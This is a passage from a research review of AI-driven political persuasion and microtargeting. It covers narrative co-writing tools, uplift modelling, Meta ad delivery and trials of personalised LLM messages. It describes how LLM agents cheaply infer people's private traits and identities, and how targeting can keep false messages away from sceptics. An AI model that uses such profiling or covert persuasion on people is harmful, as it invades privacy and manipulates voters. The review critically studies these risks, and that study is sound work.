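Giving people information about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy. It was the least effective way to get signatures, but it still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. By analogy, Walter might need an argument for the levy, while Ines might only need help planning when to vote.

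Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could have missed a moderate correlation. The reversal in the information strategy's ranking is stronger evidence that the two effects differ.

The trial against experts included a similar test with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the donated share by 6.6 percentage points and the model increased it by 21.3, a difference of 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per person. This time the model's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, a more practical kind of information. The canvassers had to type, without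 the voice and physical presence they could use on a doorstep.

Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's experiments, which had more than 80,000 participants. Members of the institute worked on the *Levers*, expert and petition trials, which also share many methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated teams would be. All three trials used paid participants, and the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political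 views* (2026) gives reason to doubt that effects this large occur in ordinary life.

### Stories about the reader's own life

A story about a cleaner's breakfast contains few checkable claims, so if stories persuade, they must do so by other means. The evidence so far doesn't show that stories are more persuasive than facts in conversation. In the *Levers* experiments, the information prompt was more persuasive than the storytelling prompt. In the trial against experts, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

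*ARGUS* (2026) analyses replies on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Replies that were more like stories succeeded more often, particularly when they aroused curiosity or suspense, but replies that aroused more surprise succeeded less often. These are correlations, and people who can create suspense may simply be better writers.

The source of a story seems to matter too. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), AI-written stories grounded in people's experiences produced more respect and trust than stories that consisted mostly of opinions. But trust doesn't always help the person who gives it. In an experiment from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI system's predictions without making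 their decisions substantially more accurate.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about themselves. Their program divides the work among four AI agents. In the current version, all four use the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, with different instructions.

A participant fills in a form about their circumstances. The Initializer writes an opening scene based on the answers, the Predictor predicts how the event would affect this person, and the Storyteller combines the scene and the effects into a plot. The participant sees the opening scene and continues the story. Whenever they pause, the Autocompleter suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore. It bases its suggestions on the profile, the scene, the plot and the text so far, so a plot the participant doesn't see helps steer them.

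The first trial had 1,007 participants, and the treatment group used the program to write about a 14-month wait for a specialist caused by cuts to training grants. In the second trial, which had 894 participants, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each trial, one control group read an expert-written story on the same general topic, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Ashkinaze and his colleagues measured how close the risk felt to participants' own lives and how much they supported policies to address it.

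| Effect of the As-If Machine | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 SD | 0.38 SD |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 SD | 0.90 SD |
| Attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 SD (not significant) | 0.67 SD |

The risk felt closer by almost the same amount in both trials, but attitudes changed strongly only in the satellite trial. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science funding trial, the effect on attitudes was near zero among people who already knew something about the topic. The two trials also used different questions about attitudes, which may explain part of the difference. All the measurements were taken straight after the writing, so nobody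 knows how long the effects last.

Some participants objected to the details. Many found a 14-month wait implausible, and one of the program's suggestions mentioned a call to an aunt who had died. Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to inform, because a vivid scene doesn't show how likely the event is or whether the policy would prevent it. An opponent of the levy could have Walter write about the second year of roadworks outside his shop. The two years would come from finding A4, but Walter and the Autocompleter would add the empty till and the closing-down sale.

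Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the program could make invented risks feel personal, though they think users get some protection from having to write text themselves and approve each suggestion. Participants accepted only 17% of the suggestions, which suggests they kept some control over the text. But those who accepted more AI text did not shift more than those who accepted less. If the effect came mainly from the scenario and the participants' own writing, being able to reject suggestions may protect them less than it seems to.

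The trials also do not show that splitting the work among four agents helped. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the whole system and did not separate the effects of personalisation, the opening scene or co-writing. The expert story in the science trial was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, so it differed from the participants' stories in its events and mood as well as its author. The unrelated task kept the co-writing but changed the topic. To test whether dividing the work helped, researchers would need another group whose scenes, plots and suggestions all came from a single agent.

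In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) entered three models in debates on British politics. Each model debated alone, as a team of agents that drafted sentences and chose the most persuasive ones, and as a team that could also search a store of arguments. Online readers ranked all nine versions above all 13 human debaters, who were computer science undergraduates. The models did much worse under formal rules of argument, and the students remained competitive. The gap between the two rankings was wider for the team versions, so dividing the work may do more to make a text sound convincing than to improve its argument. Robinson and colleagues asked readers which debater was more persuasive but did not measure whether the debates changed the readers' own opinions.

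## Targeting: how a system decides who receives which message

The narrating stage produces several texts for the levy campaign, and the targeting stage matches them to residents in four steps. It collects or infers a profile of each resident, predicts how that resident would respond to each text, assigns the resident one text or none, and delivers any text it assigned. A campaign with a list of email addresses can take all four steps itself. A campaign that advertises on Facebook or Instagram leaves delivery to Meta, which owns both platforms and uses software that makes its own predictions about who should see each ad.

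### Clicks and changed minds

Advertising systems often predict who will click on a message or react to it, because the platform records clicks and reactions immediately. But the people most likely to click may not be the people the message would change. Suppose the levy campaign could write to three groups of 1,000 residents each, with these invented results:

| Residents | Click on the message | Vote yes without it | Vote yes with it | Change (points) |
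|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a bus users' group | 10% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Shopkeepers near the roadworks | 6% | 30% | 28% | −2 |
| Occasional bus passengers | 3% | 50% | 53% | +3 |

If the campaign can send 2,000 messages and chooses the people most likely to click, it writes to the bus users' group and the shopkeepers. The bus users would have voted the same way without a message. The shopkeepers click because they are worried about their street, and the campaign loses 20 votes by reminding them. If it writes only to the occasional passengers, it gains 30 votes with half as many messages.

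The last column shows the uplift, the change that a message causes in a given kind of person compared with not receiving it. In symbols:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X is a person's profile, and x is one particular profile, such as "occasional bus passenger". Y is the outcome the campaign cares about, here 1 for a yes vote and 0 for anything else. Y(1) and Y(0) are the same person's outcomes with and without the message, respectively. E means the average, and the vertical bar limits that average to people whose profile is x. τ (tau) is the uplift for those people. For the occasional passengers it is 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

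Ines either gets the message or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The campaign has to withhold the message from a random half of the people with her profile and compare the two halves. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, ran a related experiment during the 2020 US presidential election. Some participants saw one of five anti-Biden advertisements, chosen at random, and a model trained on their answers predicted a person's opinion of Biden from the advertisement and the person's traits. If everyone sees an advertisement, the data can show which one works best for a person, but not whether sending that person nothing would have been better.

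Small differences in uplift also take a lot of data to detect. The earlier example trial of 1,000 residents had a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If the campaign divides those residents into two equal groups and compares how well the text works on each, the margin doubles to about 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the groups, the campaign would need about 19,600 people.

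An average can hide such differences. If a message gains 3 points in one group and loses 3 in another of the same size, a trial that reports only the average will show no effect. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital platforms for mostly measuring average effects and neglecting the subgroups that campaigns target. The criticism seems fair, but researchers who search through enough subgroups after a trial will find an apparent effect in one of them by chance.

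The best targets also depend on what Y measures. The petition trials suggest that a campaign that wants to change opinions may need to reach different people from one that wants signatures. *Political influence through microtargeting* presents an economic model of elections in which messages lead voters to learn about their own preferences, and voting has a cost. Under some assumptions about that cost, a politician should target their own weak supporters and the opponent's strong supporters. The paper offers this theoretical result as a rational explanation for negative campaigning.

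### When matching pays

Once a system has estimates of uplift, it can match messages to people. Suppose the city consists of two equal groups, bus users and drivers, and the campaign has two messages. Message A raises support by 4 points among bus users and 2 among drivers. Message B raises it by 2 among bus users and 3 among drivers.

| Strategy | Bus users | Drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
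| Send A to everybody | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Send B to everybody | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Match perfectly | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Match with profiles that are 70% accurate | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.05 |

Perfect matching gains half a point more than the best single message. If profiles put 70% of each group in the right category, 70% of the bus users get A and 30% get B, so their average gain is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. Drivers average 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. The campaign gains 3.05 points overall, so the errors remove nine-tenths of the benefit of matching.

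Targeting helps only when people respond differently to the messages and the profiles are accurate enough to tell them apart. Here the break-even accuracy is two-thirds. At 60% the average falls to 2.9, and the campaign would do better to send A to everybody. If A were the stronger message in both groups, better profiles wouldn't help at all.

### What a model can infer about a person

Campaigns have long targeted messages using records such as age, address and party registration. Language models can add traits that a person never stated. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that they can infer a writer's location, age, income and sex from text, more accurately and at a larger scale than older methods. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier research. A blogger complains about waiting for a hook turn and about the price of a 34D, and remembers watching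 *Twin Peaks* after school. A hook turn is a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the series dates from the early 1990s. From these details, a model can infer that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne.

An AI agent, a model that can search and take several steps by itself, can infer more by combining sources. In another of the paper's examples, a student posts a conference's acceptance email with their name hidden and says the paper is their first. A second post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university, so the agent can find the student's name by searching the conference's public list of papers for an author from that university.

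The researchers built an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and affiliation. It produced profiles in under ten minutes and for less than $3 per person, and over 90% of the facts in them were accurate. At that price, profiles of 100,000 voters would cost less than $300,000, which a national campaign could afford more easily than the levy's supporters. The imagined attacker starts from sites such as Google Scholar, where researchers leave an unusual amount of information under their real names. Ines, who cleans offices, may have left far less online.

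The 90% figure also measures a different kind of accuracy from the one that mattered in the matching example. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the goal of attribute inference as maximising the number of correct guesses over all users and all traits, with every trait counting the same. Targeting depends on accuracy on the few traits that separate people who respond differently. A system that got Walter's age, sex, district and occupation right but wrongly inferred that he takes the bus would score 80% and still send him the wrong message.

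Photographs can also reveal a person's location. *Position* (2025) recounts that in April 2025, ChatGPT users uploaded pictures of dimly lit bars and random street corners, and the model often identified the place. The paper found that only 5.8% of published research on privacy and language models dealt with such indirect inference.

If the narrating stage talks with people, it can build the profile during the conversation. Residents chatting about buses may have no reason to mention what the campaign wants to know, but *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that a model can infer more over repeated conversations. *Beyond PII* adds that people may disclose more than they intend to a chatbot that seems human and uses persuasive strategies.

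An advertiser who can't select people by a trait can use a proxy, an attribute that tends to go with it. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes an experiment by Matz and colleagues that used proxies to reach people with particular personalities, an approach Cambridge Analytica later turned out to be using. People clicked more often on advertisements that suited their personality. This is evidence that proxies can find people with a given trait, but a click doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

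The same paper also discusses the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert campaigns on American social media and used proxies for ethnicity to target its advertisements. In a later survey, voters whose ethnicity matched the intended audience were less likely than others to recognise misinformation in the advertisements or to report them. So targeting can protect a false message by keeping it away from the people most likely to object, even if it doesn't make the message more persuasive.

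### The returns to political microtargeting

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the main test of political microtargeting from before language models could write the messages. The researchers chose among finished video advertisements and did not personalise any text, so their experiment isolates the targeting stage.

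MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the two phases, which took place online in 2022. In the first, more than 23,000 people watched one of many advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or read basic information about the policy instead. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. In the second phase, some of the more than 5,000 new participants were in a control group. The others saw the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or one the model picked for them.

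Targeting by a single trait, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everybody the single best advertisement. That is much more than the 17% gain from perfect matching in the levy example, and it requires messages that appeal to quite different people. If message A moved bus users by 5 points and drivers by 0, and message B moved bus users by 0 and drivers by 3.5, the best single message would average 2.5 points and perfect matching 4.25, which is 70% more.

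Using up to four traits added no further benefit. This counts against the idea that campaigns need thousands of facts about each voter, and it suggests that cheap profiling by AI agents is less useful for persuasion than for stalking or fraud. But finer differences between people may still exist. Each added trait splits the participants into smaller groups, and even 23,000 people, divided among many advertisements, may have been too few to estimate the effects in each group well.

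The benefit of targeting also varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller still in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that political campaigns lack the data that make commercial targeting work. A company learns who bought its product and can adjust its targeting continually, but a campaign rarely learns how anybody voted, so it would have to pay for trials like these to find out what works.

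Later research has mostly been less favourable to matching. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) built messages from interchangeable parts: an emotional opening, a benefit such as jobs or security, and policies for five areas, including transport and homes. In March 2025 they showed pairs of these messages to a representative sample of British people and asked them to choose one from each pair. They then combined the most popular parts into one message for everybody, and trained a model to predict which parts each person would like.

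In a separate sample, the message for everybody raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%. The matched messages outperformed it only among people who already favoured climate action. Support fell more among people shown parts the model expected them to dislike than it rose among people shown parts they were expected to like. Targeting might likewise help the levy's opponents more than its supporters. Opponents could tell Walter only about the roadworks and Ines only about the burden on poorer households.

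The comparison has a weakness, because the model learned from people's choices between messages, which show what they prefer but not what would change their opinions. A committed environmentalist, for example, can strongly prefer a message they already agree with. A model trained on measured uplift might have done better. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* examined the related subject of tailored wording and likewise found no clear advantage over a good generic message.

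### How Meta's software picks the audience

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who saw what, but an advertiser on Meta's platforms has less control. To decide whether to show someone an advertisement, Meta's software weighs the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the person will react, and the quality of the advertisement. In its Advantage+ system, Meta treats the advertiser's choice of audience as a suggestion, so an advertisement can go to people outside that audience and miss people within it. The predicted chance of a reaction depends partly on the advertisement's text, so two advertisements with identical settings but different wording can reach different people.

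In the 2026 conference paper *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested what this does to advertisements written by language models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write 780 texts to promote articles in *The Guardian*, most of them for women, men, young adults or older adults. To personalise the texts, the models adapted the language and tone, added themes that the article didn't contain, or emphasised parts of the article that might interest the group. The researchers then selected the best texts for a single travel article.

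In the first live test, each group in the United Kingdom received five versions: a picture without text, a general text and three personalised texts. No kind of personalisation significantly increased reactions overall. Language adapted to older adults seemed to put them off. Of those it reached, 14% reacted, compared with 19% for the general text and 13% for the picture alone. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults most often preferred the general text.

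Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 4 percentage points. El Fraihi and colleagues also found that the personalised advertisements mostly cost less per reaction, and they conclude that Meta's software favours them even when users don't react more. But the version in young adults' language, which cost €0.10 per reaction against €0.13 for the general text, also drew reactions from 26% of the young people it reached, against 20% for the general text. Some of the saving may come from a real difference in appeal that the test was too small to establish.

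The last experiment gives clearer evidence about delivery. The researchers removed all restrictions on the audience, set the software to maximise reactions, and ran 30 identical copies of each advertisement for 12 hours. They compared the audience that saw each text with the audience that saw the picture alone. A dagger marks statistically significant differences.

| Text written for | Share of the audience | Picture only | Adapted language | Added themes | Changed emphasis |
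|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4%† | 58.9%† | 58.7%† |
| Men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2%† | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Young adults | Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1%† |
| Older adults | Aged 55 and over | 14.1% | 8.1%† | 7.9%† | 14.7% |

A text in language meant for women cut the share of men in its audience by 8 percentage points, although nobody had asked Meta to target women. Two of the texts meant for older adults instead reduced the share of older people by more than two-fifths. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that personalised text can't overcome a prediction that a group will be uninterested, and may strengthen it.

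Each result comes from one text about one article, so another text in the same style might reach a different audience. The researchers compared the personalised texts with a picture rather than a general text, so part of a shift could come from having any text at all. That can't explain the whole result for gender, because the share of men in the audience differed by 10 percentage points between the texts adapted for women and for men.

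In the levy campaign, the narrating system therefore affects the targeting even if the campaign never gives it that job. A text that addresses Walter as an older shopkeeper could reach fewer older shopkeepers than a photograph of a bus would. If the campaign asks Meta to maximise reactions, the software will look for people like the bus users' group and the shopkeepers in the first example, who click the most but whose votes the message doesn't gain.

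The campaign can't easily correct this with Meta's testing tool. The tool divides an audience into one group for each advertisement, but Meta's software still chooses who in each group sees it. A text can therefore appear more effective because it reached people who react to everything. To estimate uplift, the campaign would have to randomly assign residents to two groups before delivery, withhold its advertisements from one group, and later compare everyone in both, including people in the other group who were never shown an advertisement.

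## Does fitting the message to the person make it more persuasive?

So far the levy campaign has chosen between two finished texts. It could instead give the narrating system each resident's profile and have it write thousands of texts, each for one reader. Language models make this cheap, and much of the worry about AI in elections is based on the assumption that tailored texts are more persuasive. Randomised trials have produced conflicting results on this.

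The measured benefit of personalisation depends heavily on what researchers compare the personalised text with. The natural comparison is the best generic text, because a campaign that doesn't personalise would send that to everybody. Many trials instead use a text written for a different kind of person, which makes personalisation look better. In the earlier example of bus users and drivers, perfect matching beat the best single message by half a point, but it would have beaten sending each group the other's message by 1.5 points.

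### Advertisements matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favorable results for personalized messages, from seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. The researchers gave early versions of ChatGPT short prompts for advertisements and political appeals that suited a particular trait or moral value, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". They then tested whether people who scored higher on a trait responded better to the text written for it. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Texts for extraverts and for people open to new experiences did fairly well, but texts for agreeable people didn't.

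Six of the seven studies had no generic text for comparison. In the seventh, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced trait, and the researchers compared these with generic advertisements for the same products. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip, though the confidence interval for this difference only just excluded zero. For Nike shoes, neither difference was significant.

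In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), a language model rephrased real political advertisements from Facebook, once for people high in openness to experience and once for people low in it. A second model, trained to infer personality from what people read, checked the rewrites by scoring each version. The researchers picked the ten pairs whose scores differed most and showed one version from each pair to about 800 British people, who rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Ratings of ChatGPT's versions fell by 0.03 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and text. The fall for the older GPT-3 was 0.01, which could be chance. Two further studies, with 440 and about 800 people, used the original advertisements and found falls of 0.07 and 0.08.

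Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 readers. But a reader counted as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement crossed the middle of the scale, which is much less than changing their vote. The studies also did not test a generic version written by the same model.

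Some of the same researchers later reported that political advertisements matched to personality kept a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up alerted people to the targeting (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had 400 Americans rate one-line advertisements for an invented phone. Readers high in openness gave the advertisement GPT-3.5 wrote for open people 4.14 out of 5, while other readers gave it 3.71. Neurotic readers rated the advertisement for neurotic people no higher than other readers did, and possibly a little lower. Because the researchers compared different readers' ratings of the same text, the higher rating from open people may only reflect a greater interest in new phones, so it is weak evidence for personalisation.

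### A debate with GPT-4, and a correction

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold live debates on propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

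Participants whose opponent was GPT-4 and had the six facts about them had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than those who debated a person without the facts (95% interval 26% to 161%). But this comparison changes both the opponent and the information the opponent had. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them.

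Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant too, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, their *Author Correction* (2026) changed the value to 0.07 because of a calculation error. The six facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The correction affects how people may cite the result more than it changes the evidence, which was never strong. With only 150 debates of each kind, the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The facts didn't detectably help human debaters.

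### The large political trials

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, directly compares personalised text with generic text. In an experiment with 8,587 Americans, GPT-4 wrote arguments of about 200 words on one of four issues while participants waited. One group got a generic argument. A second got an argument based on one to nine facts about them, from a list of ten including age, occupation, religion and party. A third got an argument based on incorrect facts about them. The table gives the effect of each type of argument in points, compared with a control group that read nothing.

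| Issue | Generic | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted average** | **6.2** | **4.8** | **3.1** |

On China and NATO, the generic argument did significantly better than the personalised one. Across all four issues, its lead of 1.4 points could be chance. The 95% interval for personalisation, calculated from the reported P value, runs from roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so this trial makes a gain of even one point unlikely. Each additional fact added only 0.13 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

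Hackenburg and Margetts suggest two reasons why a profile might make a text worse. GPT-4 may have modelled the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, and it may also have treated every Democrat, say, as the average Democrat and produced a stereotype. A model given the fact that Walter owns a shop might write about taxes on small businesses when he is more concerned about the roadworks.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, also found no clear gain from personalizing messages in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's opinion, in a single message or a short conversation. Most versions moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the single message based on a personal profile did no better than the generic one. The smallest difference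 the experiments could reliably detect was about 1.5 to 2 points, so they may have missed a smaller gain.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 changed the presentation of the messages more than their arguments. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of every message, the summaries for the personalised and generic messages overlapped heavily. The researchers treat this as a strength because it keeps the quality of the arguments constant. But it also means that they tested a narrow form of personalisation, like telling both Ines and Walter about night buses in two different tones of voice, whereas a campaign would want to tell them about different findings.

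In the *Levers* experiments, by comparison, a profile added 0.4 points.

### Donations, abusive posts and heart rates

Three papers from 2026 extend the question beyond political opinions and ordinary profiles. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had participants read six short posts from cancer charities and let them divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a reader with different characteristics.

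In the first study, with 658 people, the personalised posts raised no more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, the personalised posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and the generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but changed the human ones, whose writers now personalised posts for people like themselves and competed for a prize. The gain from personalisation didn't differ detectably between human and AI posts, but readers in the second study rated GPT-4.5's personalised and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and its wrongly personalised posts at 4.55.

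A wrong profile reduced the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts more than a right one increased it. The political trial by Hackenburg and Margetts shows the same asymmetry, since arguments based on wrong facts about the reader had half the effect of generic ones. The climate messages that Sorace and colleagues tested in Britain also showed this asymmetry.

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, had a small open model reply to abusive posts on Reddit. Some versions of the system also received the preceding messages, ten older posts by the same author, or both. More than 4,700 raters judged the replies. In one experiment, replies that drew on both sources scored higher than generic ones for their likely effect on the abusive author. In a second experiment, where raters also saw the context, only the version without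 the author's older posts had a significant advantage on that question, so it's unclear how much the personal history contributed.

Four other versions did worse than the generic replies, mainly because of extra training on unsuitable examples, according to Cima and colleagues. Their raters were also guessing how somebody else would react. In an earlier field experiment cited in the paper, AI replies adapted to each hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

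A profile can include data that changes during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after every turn and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

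Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adapting chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, against 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the adapting chatbot's side on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

These are large effects from a very small sample, and the bodily signals may not be responsible. Wei and colleagues gave the ordinary chatbot neither the measurements nor the instructions to adapt. The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% of the ordinary chatbot's. Perhaps people found a chatbot that made statements more convincing than one that kept questioning them. Giving the model another person's heart rate would help separate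 these possibilities.

### Why the results differ

The trials differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why they disagree.

| Trial | What the model used | Alternative | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, six studies | A trait, value or political leaning | Text for other people | Ratings, stated spending | Usually |
| Matz and colleagues, one study | A personality trait | Generic text | Ratings, stated spending | One product of two |
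| Simchon and colleagues, AI versions | Openness | Text for the opposite trait | Ratings | Very small or none |
| Meguellati and colleagues | A personality trait | Readers without the trait | Ratings | One trait of two |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Same model without them | Change in agreement | Uncertain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts | Generic text | Opinion | None |
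| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political facts | Generic text | Change in opinion | None detected |
| *Levers* experiments | Facts about the participant | Same model without them | Opinion | 0.4 points |
| Caffier and colleagues | Four facts | Generic text | Donations | One study of two |
| Cima and colleagues | Old posts and conversation | Generic text | Ratings by third parties | Some versions |
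| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Model without sensing | Ratings, change in opinion | Yes, among 24 people |

Differences between study results depend a good deal on what the matched text is compared with. Gains are most consistent when the comparison is a mismatched text. Hackenburg and Margetts compared personalised arguments with both mismatched and generic ones. The personalised arguments appeared 1.7 points better than the mismatched ones but 1.4 points worse than the generic ones. Neither average difference was significant, but the same data could be cited for or against personalisation.

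A strong generic text also leaves less for a profile to add. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasion even when it had no profile, whereas Matz and colleagues only asked for a short advertisement. In the political trial, the generic argument's lead over the personalised ones was largest on China and NATO, the two issues where the generic argument was most persuasive. This is weaker support than it looks, because there were only four issues and any chance error that inflated the generic argument's effect would also have inflated its lead. Caffier and colleagues gave the model the same instructions for personalised and generic posts, apart from the description of the reader, and still found a gain from personalisation in one study and none in the other.

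Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, objected in a published letter that the political trial used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological traits, and that GPT-4 had barely personalised its arguments. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that the personalisation may have been too weak and that other methods might work. But they point out that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts.

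Some of the evidence from Matz and colleagues counts against the letter's explanation. In one of their studies, people's answers to a single question about political ideology predicted which speeches on climate change they found persuasive. The profiles in the political trial also included ideology, so they were at least as rich. The gain probably depended on something else in the design, such as the comparison with mismatched speeches. The personality profiles used to write messages weren't very rich either. In pretests, ChatGPT piled the traits in fuller profiles on top of one another instead of combining them, so the researchers used one trait at a time. Still, psychological traits could prove more useful than demographic ones, since none of these trials compared the two kinds of profile against the same generic text.

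Salvi and colleagues' estimate suggests that conversation might make a profile more valuable, but the much larger *Levers* experiments suggest that it adds little. One reason may be that a chatbot can build its own profile from the person's replies. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each of three stages, so it had less chance to learn this way. That could have made the six facts more useful, if they helped at all.

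Ratings also account for part of the disagreement, since people can admire an argument without accepting it. In one study by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw a single version of an advertisement and of a political speech. Matched versions got higher ratings, but matching had no significant effect on how much people would spend or donate. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41, though a correlation of that size leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Ratings don't always exaggerate the effect of matching. In the second donation study, personalised posts raised more money without getting significantly higher ratings.

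Chance could explain much of what remains. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial needs about 19,600 people split between two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, and about 122,500 for a gain of 0.4. Adjusting for people's starting opinions lowers these numbers to about 7,100 and 44,100 if opinions before and after correlate at 0.8. A significant result from a small trial will therefore tend to overstate the gain, while a null result from a few thousand people can't rule out the 0.4-point gain in the *Levers* experiments. But low statistical power can't explain why the personalised arguments on China did 4.7 points worse than the generic ones.

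### Thin profiles and long histories

Personalisation may add little because people differ less than campaigners think. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages persuaded different groups by similar amounts. This explanation fits both the large trials and the finding that nine facts did not work noticeably better than one.

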